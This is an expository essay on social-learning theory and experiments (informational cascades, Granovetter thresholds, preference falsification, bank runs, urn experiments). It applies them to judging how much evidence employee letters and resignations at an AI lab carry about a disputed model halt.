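Wrong cascades can last forever in this model because no employee ever has a signal stronger than 2.3. Economists call such signals bounded. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied unbounded signals, where the next person always has some chance of holding private evidence that outweighs the public evidence. With two states, people then eventually herd on the right choice, because someone with strong enough private evidence will break any wrong herd.

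A herd also becomes more convincing as it grows, because each new member might have refused. Suppose one employee in twenty, at random, has seen the full test results and knows whether the halt is well grounded. Each further person asked to sign then has a 5% chance of refusing if it is well grounded, and no chance of refusing if it is groundless. Each extra signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in favor of the halt being groundless, and a hundred have a combined ratio of about 170. If only one employee in a thousand has seen the results, the combined ratio for a hundred extra signatures is just 1.1. If the only informed insiders are directors, whom nobody asks to sign, the extra signatures add no evidence.

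Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that no data can distinguish overwhelming signals that are extremely rare from ones that never occur. Even where they do occur, learning can be very slow. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, note that the number of people who choose wrongly is then certain to be finite, but its average can be infinite because wrong runs are occasionally so long. They find that, for a broad class of signals that lead to this slow learning, a planner can't speed it up by controlling what each person learns about earlier choices. Precise information about earlier choices makes people rely on it and ignore their own signals, while vague information leads to more mistakes. Paying people to go against the crowd can work if the planner is willing to offer unlimited sums, although the amount paid out can be tiny. So a lab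 is unlikely to solve the problem just by changing how it displays a running tally of signatures.

Results also change when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a model is harmless, moderately dangerous or extremely dangerous, and each employee gets a reading of the danger with bell-shaped random error. A very high reading makes extreme danger nearly certain and a very low one nearly rules out any danger, but no single reading can make anyone nearly certain that the danger is moderate. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that these ordinary signals therefore fail the unbounded condition when there are three or more possibilities.

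Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, gives an example in which investors want to buy a share if it is undervalued, hoping for a rebound, or overvalued, hoping to ride a bubble, but not if it is fairly priced. With some initial beliefs, everyone buys regardless of their private evidence, because no signal can establish that the price is fair. Adding an option to sell, which is best when the share is overvalued, restores learning. Chen also disproves a conjecture that a group's initial beliefs don't affect whether it learns. In another example, people with the same signals and preferences learn the truth from some initial beliefs and herd from others. What staff thought of their leaders before a decision could therefore affect whether, and how quickly, their later choices settle on the truth.

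### One rumour, many signatures

So far each employee has had a separate source of information. If ten employees have all heard the same rumour, their signals count as only one, with a ratio of 2.3, and all ten are wrong if the rumour is wrong.

Most real cases fall in between. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) models a queue in which each person has a fixed chance of relying on the previous person's source and otherwise uses a fresh one. If that chance is one half and a fresh source is right 70% of the time, a second signal that matches the first has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or only 1.3. Ten matching signals have a combined ratio of about 26, compared with about 4,800 if every source were fresh. A signal that contradicts the previous one keeps its full ratio of 2.3, because only a fresh source can produce a change. When people share sources,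 an outsider should therefore give more weight to a dissenter than to one more person who agrees.

Shared sources do not always make the group's decision worse, because people who know about the overlap are harder to convince. Suppose employees initially think the halt is 60% likely to be well grounded. With independent sources, two signatures are enough to make a third employee ignore a signal that supports the halt. If each person has an even chance of sharing the previous person's source, it takes three signatures. The third employee's choice then still reveals something, so later employees have more information. Awaya and Krishna find that as the overlap increases, the probability that the group herds on the wrong choice repeatedly rises and then drops suddenly. In some circumstances, the group decides better with a little overlap than with none.

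This benefit disappears if people don't notice that they share a source. Mudekereza (2025) finds that people who overlook the correlation between the actions they observe become too sure of their conclusions, which leads to polarisation and cascades. Employees who have all read the same leaked message may not realise how much of their colleagues' confidence comes from it.

### Mistaking imitation for judgement

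The cascade model assumes that people know those ahead of them may also have been following others. Eyster and Rabin (2010) instead assume that people take each earlier choice to reflect only the chooser's private evidence. If 100 people go one by one into restaurant A, a rational diner counts two signals, while a naive diner counts 100. An outsider who made the same mistake about a ten-signature cascade would use a likelihood ratio of 4,800 instead of 5.4.

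Naive people can settle on the wrong answer even where rational people would always end up with the right one. In Eyster and Rabin's main example, each person's action reveals exactly how confident they are, as though every employee announced a probability. The second person's announcement combines the first two signals. The third person treats that announcement as if it reflected only the second person's signal, adds it to the first announcement, and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. In simulations, the group became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

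In a rational cascade, 16% of herds are wrong, but the public evidence never justifies more than 84% confidence. Rational followers therefore can't be both often wrong and nearly certain, though naive ones can. Similarly, *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) shows that in a yes-or-no choice, a rational observer stops updating once a cascade starts, while a naive observer's confidence can grow without limit. If hundreds of signers who have seen no evidence all sound certain, outsiders have some reason to suspect that the signers have been counting one another's signatures as evidence.

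Eyster and Rabin say that their model is too extreme to describe behaviour fully, and experiments have tested how far people make this mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) explain that rational people should imitate only to a limited extent, and should often do the opposite of what some predecessors did, because so much of what a crowd does repeats earlier choices. But they doubt that anyone corrects fully for this repetition when all their neighbours have picked the same restaurant.

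### Reading a list of names

An outsider reading a published letter should first find out who signed early, because in the basic model those people supplied all the evidence. Many letters list names alphabetically, which hides the order. When people can choose when to act, the best informed have the least to gain from waiting. In one model described in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, everyone waits until the best-informed person moves, and then all the others follow at once. Hundreds of signatures in one evening could therefore rest on a single person's evidence. At a real lab, the first signer may have been the angriest employee or the one with the least to lose, rather than the best informed.

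What the early signers had seen matters as much as who they were. Two evaluators who ran different tests have two signals, while managers who both read the same company-wide message have at most one between them. If the message was public, an outsider may have already counted that signal.

The outsider also needs to know what later signers could see when they decided. If six organisers chose separately before the letter circulated, their signatures have a combined ratio of about 160 in the model, even if everyone after them was copying. Each refusal cancels one signature. If someone asked ten employees in private and seven signed while three declined, the lead is four and the ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30. This is much stronger evidence than a unanimous list of ten produced by a cascade. Banerjee notes that people in his model might all agree, before knowing their places in the queue,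 to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

Hiding the history from later people has less predictable effects. *Informative Imitation* (2026) models people who see only a few predecessors and can't tell how long a herd has lasted. In this model, a herd becomes more informative when uninformed people are more willing to join it, the reverse of what the basic model would suggest. The same conditions can also lead to several stable patterns of behaviour, so an outsider who knew everything about the signals might still not know how informative a signature was.

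A signature is also a crude way to express an opinion, because someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure sign the same thing. Letting employees give a probability would reveal more, but adding only one neutral option could reveal less. The survey gives an example in which each person's signal is right 70% of the time and the loss from an error grows with the square of its size. Following one's own signal then has an expected loss of 0.3, while choosing the midpoint has a certain loss of 0.25. The first person therefore picks the midpoint whatever their signal, and so does everyone after them. With five evenly spaced options instead of three, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

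## Money, fear and coordination as reasons to join in

Employees in a cascade copy their colleagues only because the colleagues may know something. People also join in out of self-interest. A payoff externality exists when one person's reward from an act depends on how many others take it. For example, a company can punish the first signer of a letter more easily than the five-hundredth. An employee certain that a halt was justified may therefore still sign a letter against it, and a whole workforce can do the same without anyone learning anything about the halt. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that most real cases mix information with rewards, punishments and externalities, so outsiders usually have to judge how much of each was present.

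### Thresholds and a running count

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. In the main example, 100 people are standing in a square, and their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the next, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

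A staff letter that shows a running count of signatures works the same way. Suppose employees expect management to punish ten signers at random, at a cost of $500,000 each. With n signers, each one's expected loss is $5 million divided by n. An employee who values colleagues' approval for signing at $50,000 will sign once about 100 others have, and one who values it at $10,000 will wait for about 500. Neither calculation depends on whether the halt was well grounded. If everyone decides this way, even a complete list of names has a likelihood ratio of 1. If only the first signer acts on evidence, and that evidence is right 70% of the time, the whole list has a ratio of 2.3, the same as the first signature alone.

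A letter that fails is just as hard to interpret. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that for everyone to join, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less, for every number L smaller than the size of the group. If all 100 employees have a threshold of 1, they are very keen to sign, but nobody does because nobody will go first. In Granovetter's first crowd, the average threshold is 49.5, yet everyone acts.

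Chance therefore matters a great deal. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so more than half end up with at most one rioter. Friendships can also change the outcome. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not normally join when 48 out of 100 people have. But if those 48 include 15 of that person's 20 friends, and friends count double, the person would see the proportion as 52.5% and join.

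Macy and Evtushenko find that group outcomes become more predictable when individuals are slightly unpredictable. Occasionally someone joins before reaching their threshold, which can carry the group past a gap in thresholds or start a movement that had no instigator. The outcome is then less likely to depend on a single missing person. But they agree with Granovetter that a group's behavior doesn't necessarily match what its members want.

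### Why opposition stays hidden

Preference falsification means misstating one's views in public because of social or material pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In the model, people weigh the reputation they gain from taking a side against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. The reputational gain grows with the number of others on that side. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is negligible.

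A simplified version shows how far public and private opinion can diverge. Suppose the value to an employee of taking a side rises in proportion to the share of colleagues on it, up to 10 if all are, and that misrepresenting their own view subtracts 4. An employee who privately opposes a halt will sign a letter against it only if they expect more than 30% of the staff to sign, while one who privately supports the halt will sign only if they expect more than 70% to. If private opinion is split equally, there are three stable outcomes: nobody signs, half sign, or everyone signs.

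Now suppose that 80% privately oppose the halt. Nobody signs while everyone expects that nobody else will. Then something minor, perhaps an outburst at a meeting, convinces people that a third of the staff will sign. The 80% sign, and the other 20%, now badly outnumbered, sign too. Outsiders see support for the halt go from apparently complete to zero within hours, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

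Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Afterwards, many writers found causes that made the revolution look inevitable. The theory is easy to abuse, because anyone can attribute silence to hidden opposition. It is more useful with separate evidence of private opinion, such as an anonymous poll taken before the public change.

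Kuran expects people with the strongest private preference for the losing side to be the last to switch sides, because pretending is hardest for them. He argues that the Shah's supporters did abandon him at different times. The last employees still refusing to sign a popular letter are therefore likely to hold their view strongly, whether or not they have good evidence for it.

### Leaving because others are leaving

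A lab can lose its staff even if nothing is wrong with it, much as a sound bank can fail when its depositors panic. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, model a bank whose investments return R for each unit deposited if left for two periods, but only the original unit if the bank has to end them after one. The bank promises r, which is more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early. The depositors who wait share whatever is left. If a fraction f withdraws early, each unit left in the bank pays

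R × (1 − r × f) / (1 − f),

or nothing if the money has run out.

Suppose each dollar deposited grows to R = 2 if left invested, the bank pays r = 1.2 to anyone who withdraws early, and a quarter of depositors need their money early. If only they withdraw, everyone else gets about 1.87 by waiting, so they wait. But if more than two-thirds withdraw, waiting pays less than 1.2, so anyone who expects that should withdraw too. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank pays the first 83% in the queue and the rest get nothing. Either outcome can happen because depositors expect it. Diamond and Dybvig say the shift in expectations that starts a run "could depend on almost anything".

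At a lab, the value of staying also depends on who else stays. An employee's shares and research prospects might be worth $2 million if all their colleagues remain, $1 million if half do, and nothing if none do. If a rival offers everyone a package worth $1.2 million, each employee does better by staying if they expect more than 60% of their colleagues to stay, and by leaving if they expect fewer. A mass departure might reflect only what employees expected of one another. If the rival has a limited number of places, employees also have a reason to hurry, as depositors do in a bank run.

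In the model, a bank can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop payments after the normal number of early withdrawals, or the government can prevent one by insuring deposits. Either can make waiting safe, so patient depositors have no reason to run. Insurance works even when nobody knows in advance how many people will really need their money early. A lab or its investors could similarly guarantee a minimum price for employees' shares. If people kept leaving after a credible guarantee, fear of losing money would be a less plausible explanation, though they might still be leaving because they didn't want to stay after so many colleagues had left.

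### Who turns out

Lohmann is more optimistic about what outsiders can learn from crowds. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that people in Leipzig, East Germany, demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) analyses 42 such demonstrations up to 1991 and argues that they undermined the regime by revealing hidden information about how bad it was. The demonstrations then slowly died out as they had less left to reveal. Lohmann calls this an informational cascade, but it differs from the kind in which later choices add no information.

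The decline is some evidence that safety in numbers was not the only motive, since people stopped coming when protest had become much safer. But they may have stopped because they had won.

In Lohmann's theory, the number of protesters matters less than how it compares with what onlookers expected. Onlookers discount extremists, who would protest whatever they knew, and pay attention to moderates. Suppose a lab has 20 senior researchers. Eight have always opposed pauses and will sign any letter against one. Each of the other 12, the moderates, decides independently and is 50% likely to sign if the latest halt is groundless and 25% likely if it is well grounded. An outsider should expect about 14 signatures in the first case and 11 in the second. If 14 sign, six of them moderates, the likelihood ratio is 2⁶ × (2/3)⁶, or about 5.6 in favour of the halt being groundless. If only ten sign, two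 of them moderates, the ratio is 2² × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.07, so a letter signed by half the senior researchers would be strong evidence that the halt was justified.

Some moderates stay out of such disputes because they hardly care which side wins, so their evidence never reaches outsiders. People may also stay out because they expect others to. In an example in Lohmann's 1997 article, ten people would each gain 1 from overturning a regime, but taking part would bring each a private loss of between 0 and 1. The revolt succeeds if at least three take part. The same people with the same losses can end up in any of three equilibria. In the first, nobody takes part and the revolt never succeeds. In the second, each person has a 3.6% chance of taking part, and the revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts. In the third, each has a 28% chance, and it succeeds 57% of the time.

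Onlookers may not draw conclusions from turnout as Lohmann's theory requires. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two survey field experiments run during a German national election. People who learned how many had turned out thought the movement was more effective, but their environmental attitudes and voting intentions did not change. Most had probably made up their minds about the climate long before, whereas few people have a settled view of a lab's unpublished tests. Even so, a long list of signatures may mainly convince the public that the staff are powerful.

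### When coordination helps people learn

Information can still spread when people want to match their colleagues. *Social Learning with Coordination Motives* (Song, 2015) models a sequence of small communities. Members of each community share one private signal, see some of the earlier communities' choices, and then act at the same time. They gain from being right and from matching others in their community. If signals are bounded in strength and each community has only one person, later people never reliably learn the truth from earlier choices, but with large enough communities there is an equilibrium in which they eventually do.

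This works because members of a community may follow their shared signal even when earlier choices are stronger evidence against it. Each expects the others to follow it and would lose more by choosing differently from them than by being wrong. The community's choice therefore still reveals its signal. At a lab, a security team might discuss its own test results and then all sign or all decline. Thirty signatures from that team would count as one signal, but ten teams deciding this way could supply ten signals, whereas an ordinary cascade might supply two.

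The result is only a possibility, because the model has several equilibria. Song also considers the equilibrium people would be most likely to choose if they were unsure what others would do. In that equilibrium, the size of the community doesn't affect learning when people can't choose which earlier actions they see. If they have to pay to see those actions and signals are bounded, larger communities can help or hinder learning. People in the model want to conform only within their own community. If a letter makes employees want to match the entire company, their teams may no longer act on separate evidence.

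### The conditions under which people sign

The effect of pressure on a signature is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of the staff would sign whatever the evidence, and the rest follow private signals that are right 70% of the time. One signature then has a likelihood ratio of

(q + 0.7 × (1 − q)) / (q + 0.3 × (1 − q)).

This ratio is 2.3 if q is 0, 1.3 if q is 0.5 and only 1.04 if q is 0.9. But only someone following their own signal can refuse, so a refusal has a ratio of 2.3 in favour of the halt at any level of pressure. Outsiders should therefore try to find out how many people refused and how the organisers collected the signatures.

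A secret ballot helps because it removes the reputational reward for joining the majority. If 60% of staff oppose a halt in a secret ballot and 95% sign a public letter against it a day later, pressure probably explains much of the difference. The ballot should ideally come before any public letter. *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann, 1994) shows that political action before a vote can add noise and make the collective decision worse.

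If employees can see a running count of signatures, outsiders should look at when each person signed. A slow start followed by hundreds of names in an hour suggests that people were waiting for others to sign first, though an alarming disclosure at that moment could have the same effect. Hiding the count makes it harder to wait for a particular number. But showing it does not always attract signers. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) cites a field experiment in which people were less likely to protest when they expected more people to take part.

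The risk of retaliation can make signatures more or less informative, depending on whom it threatens. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, people who would lose very little by protesting do so whatever they know, and people who would lose a great deal never do, so only those in between act on their evidence. If a leader's preferences differ so much from the protesters' that a protest would reveal nothing when protesters lose nothing by joining, some personal loss can make it credible. But if activists, who protest whatever they know, greatly outnumber the people acting on evidence, a small change in what protesters lose can make the people acting on evidence stop taking part altogether. Punishing people who refuse to sign raises q instead. During a dispute, the threat may also shift from signers, who fear the current leaders, to refusers, who fear whoever replaces them.

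An employee who threatens to resign gives up nothing if the threat works. One who is 95% sure that the leaders will give in expects only a 5% chance of having to decide whether to leave, and can still change their mind then. Outsiders should give more weight to people who have already resigned than to people who only threaten to, especially if they resigned before they knew how many others would.

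Money can affect employees' opinions of a halt without giving them much reason to sign a letter against it. If the halt reduces the value of everyone's shares, signers and refusers lose the same amount, and one name among 700 hardly affects the result. An employee can hope the letter succeeds and let others sign it. The incentive is much stronger if only refusers lose, for example because a rival offers jobs only to signers. A secret ballot would remove that incentive, but losing money could still lead people to believe sincerely that the halt was groundless.

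Interviewing the signers afterwards may not settle why they signed. Researchers surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. In the 1997 article, Lohmann doubts they would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed.

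## Laboratory experiments on following others

Experimenters give each participant a private signal and record it, so they know when someone goes against that signal to follow others. They don't have to rely on participants' own accounts of why they joined in.

### Guessing the urn

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt introduced the standard design in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). A die roll selects one of two urns. Urn A contains two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B contains one "a" and two "b". Six participants take turns drawing a ball from the selected urn, looking at it in private and putting it back. Each then guesses which urn was selected, and everyone learns the guess but not which ball was drawn. A correct guess earns $2 and a wrong one earns nothing.

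Each ball indicates the correct urn two-thirds of the time. In theory, a cascade begins once one urn leads by two guesses, and a fifth of cascades settle on the wrong urn.

Cascades did form, and some were wrong. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2007), in *Herding with and without payoff externalities*, compiled results from twelve earlier experiments, including Anderson and Holt's basic sessions, where 92% of choices fitted the theory. That figure overstates how well the theory predicted behavior, because following one's own ball is often the right choice anyway. Of the participants who should have gone against their own ball, 73% did. Across the twelve experiments, this share ranged from about 64% to 93%. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that even these people were reasoning as the theory assumes. In their own experiment, the rule "follow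 your own signal" explained choices much better than Bayesian updating.

The deviations matter to outsiders because they make later choices slightly informative. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, note that Anderson and Holt's participants broke a cascade more than 25% of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it. With rates of exactly 25% and 5%, the next person joins a correct cascade with probability

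2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.75, or about 88%,

and a wrong one with probability

1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.75, or about 82%.

Each extra follower therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, not the 1 that theory predicts. Ten extra followers have a combined ratio of about 2.2. A person who breaks away has a ratio of about 1.6 in the other direction, so it takes six extra followers to outweigh them.

### Cascades that break and re-form

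Anderson and Holt's sequences had only six people, too few to show whether cascades last. Goeree and his co-authors used sequences of 20 and 40 students, with signals that were right either five-ninths or six-ninths of the time. In theory, nearly every sequence should have produced one permanent cascade. Only 25 of the 322 did. In the others, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, on average between three and seven or eight times per sequence.

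In 84% of the collapses, the person who broke the cascade had a ball that contradicted it. The next cascade was wrong less than 6% of the time after a correct one broke, but right more than 21% of the time after a wrong one broke, so later cascades were right more often than early ones. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make more mistakes when a mistake costs them less money, and also give their own signal too much weight. Under those conditions beliefs eventually converge on the truth, but this can take longer than 20 or 40 choices. In two of the sequences, every participant guessed wrong.

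Signal quality made a big difference. In one extra session, where signals were right three-quarters of the time, 28 of 30 sequences had a cascade that never broke. If employees at an AI lab have only vague impressions of whether a halt was justified, and choose as these students did, a fair number of refusals should interrupt a long run of signatures. If outsiders see no refusals, the employees may have had good evidence, pressure may have kept them from refusing, or some may have refused without outsiders knowing.

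### Telling a cascade from a herd

A herd, or run of identical choices, can form without an informational cascade. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by eliciting participants' beliefs. Each participant's private signal is a number between −10 and 10, and participants have to predict whether everyone's numbers add up to more than zero. Before seeing their own number, they name a cutoff above which they will predict a total above zero.

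Suppose several people have chosen A. If the next person sets a cutoff of −10, no number could change their mind, and they are in a cascade. If they set it at −7, they will choose A unless their number is below −7. They will still choose A about 85% of the time, but a choice of B would be strong evidence because it would reveal such a low number. When both people choose A, someone who sees only their choices can't tell which of them is in a cascade. At an AI lab, a colleague could ask staff before a disputed test what result would change their minds. If someone answers "none", their signature on a later letter will add no evidence.

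### Paying people to agree

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, changed what participants earned money for. When each person earned money for their own correct guess, cascades formed as they had for Anderson and Holt. When everyone earned money if the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. This makes sense, because a participant who wants the group to be right has a reason to reveal their own signal to those who come later. In a third version, people earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, and substantial cascades formed.

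Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider paid a similar bonus in an internet experiment in which groups of 20 chose between two investments. A correct choice earned 10 points, and in one version each person earned another point for every other group member who made the same choice. Being in a unanimous group was therefore worth 19 points, almost twice as much as being right. The leading option after two choices predicted the final majority with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.08 without the bonus. Only six groups played this version, but the effect is large.

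In another version, people earned a smaller bonus only for later participants who agreed with them. They behaved much as they did with no bonus. Drehmann and colleagues conclude that participants react to what others have already done and largely ignore what others will do next. This fits Granovetter's thresholds better than the bank-run model, in which people's choices depend on what they expect others to do. If employees behave like these participants, the number of names already on a letter affects their decision to sign more than their forecast of the final count.

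### Following too little

Economists who analyzed these experiments together initially concluded that people imitate too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. For each situation, defined by a participant's signal and the series of choices before it, Weizsäcker estimated from the data whether contradicting the signal would have earned more. To earn the most, participants should contradict their own signal once the odds against it exceed 1:1, when it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds exceeded 2:1. In situations where following others was the better choice, people did so 44% of the time. They earned 53% of the possible payoff, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

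Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others* suggests that people are stubborn in this way because copying others makes them look unsure of their own analysis. This motive may be stronger among researchers, who depend on a reputation for independent judgement, than among the students in laboratory experiments.

Stubborn individuals can be good for the group. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time. Once one option leads by two choices, the odds still favor it by 1.5:1 for someone whose own signal disagrees, so a fully rational person follows and a cascade begins. That cascade will be right 69% of the time. If everyone waits for odds of 2:1, a cascade begins only after a lead of three and is right 77% of the time. A person who follows their own signal against a lead of two is more likely to be wrong, but gives everyone later one more signal to use.

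*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, argues that his method exaggerated how often people fail to follow others when they should. Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the participants had known the true figures. In a small sample, a signal that is usually right can happen to be wrong most of the time. For four of the experimental treatments, the estimates implied that the first person in line, who had nobody to follow, should have contradicted their own signal. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel also applied the method to simulated players who had correct beliefs but made occasional mistakes. In one simulation, these players chose correctly 88% of the time when following was right, but the method estimated 61%.

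Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true reliabilities and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, and found that people followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have. The average participant needed odds of about 1.6:1, rather than 2:1, to follow others. People earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid, close to the 93% they earned when their own signal was the better guide. They were not fully rational, but they learned from others moderately well.

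The 53% and the 87% are not directly comparable. On Weizsäcker's measure, random guessing earns about 50%. The comment measures earnings as a share of what the best available choice would earn, and that choice is often wrong. If it is right 65% of the time, random guessing earns 77% as much. The rise from 44% to 60% in the share of correct decisions better shows how far the new estimate differs from the old one.

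There may also be a flaw in the design that all these experiments share. From about the third person on, following others is usually right, so most possible mistakes are mistakes of following too little. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, made participants choose between drawing a private signal and seeing earlier guesses. The third person in line gains nothing from seeing the first two guesses. If each is right with probability q, both are right with probability q², and they contradict each other with probability 2q(1 − q), which leaves a coin toss. The chance of guessing correctly is therefore

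q² + q(1 − q) = q,

the same as with a signal of one's own. Most people in third place chose to see the others' guesses anyway. Because some earlier participants had copied or made mistakes, a private signal was in practice the better choice in every position. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the bias towards one's own signal in older experiments may come from the design rather than from how people think.

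People also differ widely in how readily they follow others. In *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) repeated the choice between a private signal and other people's past guesses, varying which was more reliable. About 63% of participants picked the better source more than three-quarters of the time. Another 19% nearly always chose the private signal, and 17% nearly always chose to see what others had done. An outsider reading a list of signatures can't tell which type each signer is.

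### Following too much

Eyster and Rabin's naive imitators treat copied choices as if they were independent. Suppose three employees each publish an estimate based on their own evidence. Three colleagues then each add those three estimates to their own evidence and publish the total. Someone who adds up the three totals counts the first group's evidence three times, and needs to subtract that group's estimates twice to count it only once. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which the right strategy required this kind of subtraction. Participants largely neglected the repetition and imitated too much.

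March and Ziegelmeyer's own experiments are especially relevant to informed insiders. Seven participants guessed in public, each with a signal that was right two-thirds of the time. Others watched and then guessed privately, some with signals that were right 86% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 6. The public guesses never provided more evidence than two of the weaker signals, which have a combined ratio of 4, so the well-informed watchers should always have trusted their own signals. But when public guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average well-informed watcher followed the majority. The well-informed watchers would have earned more if they had not seen the public guesses.

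Watchers with weak signals that were right only 57% of the time made the opposite mistake and held on to them too stubbornly. If employees behave the same way, those with only a vague impression will trust it too much, while those who have seen the test results may give in to a long list of names.

March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to find out why. Some people followed the crowd too readily even when they could see everyone's signals, so part of the problem was that they weighed evidence poorly. The share of watchers who were conformists was 14% when the signals were visible, 34% when other people made the public guesses, and 44% when computers that reasoned perfectly made them. Doubts about other people's competence seem to protect against excessive imitation. Colleagues at an AI lab who think highly of one another may have fewer such doubts.

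### Whether long herds get harder to break

In theory, one well-informed person can end a cascade of any length. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Fragility of Information Cascades* with 96 students in Strasbourg. Participants in one line had signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Participants in another line saw the first line's guesses and had signals that were right 80% of the time, so they should always have followed their own signals.

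Participants broke only about a third of the cascades that their signals contradicted. They broke at least half when the lead was two or three guesses, but fewer than one in six when it was four or more.

In some sessions participants also reported how likely they thought each urn was, and they earned more for accurate reports. Six guesses in a row for urn A justified about 71% confidence in this experiment, because every guess after the first could have been a copy. Six independent signals would have justified 99%. Participants' confidence kept rising with the length of the run, staying close to what independent signals would have justified. Since 97% of their choices were consistent with their stated beliefs, they followed the crowd because they believed it, much as Eyster and Rabin's naive imitators do.

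This seems to conflict with the constant collapses that Goeree and his co-authors saw. But short leads were fragile in both experiments, and Goeree's group also found that a cascade became less likely to break the longer it had lasted.

The results of Koessler and colleagues imply that late signatures by well-informed people are weaker evidence. If evaluators whose private evidence is right 80% of the time always followed it, a signature from one of them after a long herd would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If evaluators with contrary evidence instead refuse only one time in six, they sign 97% of the time when the herd is right and 87% of the time when it is wrong, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. A refusal still has a ratio of 4 against the herd. Outsiders should therefore give much more weight to a well-informed person who refuses to join a long list of signatories than to one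 who signs.

Studies of fish suggested that animals give more weight to the latest choices they see. *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people picked a route after seeing which way others had gone, and found little sign that they gave recent choices more weight. This is mildly reassuring about how people read a sequence of names, but people who treat all choices alike still give too much weight to choices that copy earlier ones.

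### Professionals and star performers

Most participants in these experiments are students, and professionals seem to follow others less. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) describes a cascade experiment with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. Drehmann and his co-authors report that these traders fitted the theory less well than students did, and were less willing to go against their own signals.

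Their own internet experiment included 267 McKinsey consultants, who knew that their groups contained only consultants. When the consultants should have ignored their own signal, they did so 16% of the time, compared with 34% for the general public. When they could see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices, the consultants' figure rose to 52%, above the public's 41%. They could evidently use the evidence themselves, but they didn't trust their colleagues to have used it properly. If AI researchers are like consultants, a unanimous letter from them is better evidence than one from students, as long as the researchers have private evidence and no other reason to sign.

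Prestige has the opposite effect. In one treatment, participants could see how much each predecessor had earned in two earlier, unrelated rounds. They tended to copy whoever had earned the most, even though those earnings should have been irrelevant. The high earners did choose correctly slightly more often, 62% of the time compared with an average of 56%. Since two lucky rounds gave a stranger noticeable influence, a famous scientist's early signature could plausibly sway many colleagues, even on a question outside that scientist's expertise.

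### What carries over to a crisis at an AI lab

Participants in an urn experiment know how reliable every signal is and that each person has drawn separately, but employees at an AI lab know neither. Even small complications lead people to make mistakes. In the internet experiment, one investment had a 55% chance of being the successful one, and each person received a tip that was right 60% of the time. A tip against the favourite should have lowered the favourite's chances to 45%. Only 54% of first movers who got such a tip acted on it, although they had no one to copy. When the two investments started out equally likely to succeed and the tips were slightly more reliable, 88% of first movers acted on their tip. Evidence about a dismissal or a dangerous model is far harder to weigh, so employees probably make larger errors, but we can't tell from the experiments whether they would follow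 others too much or too little.

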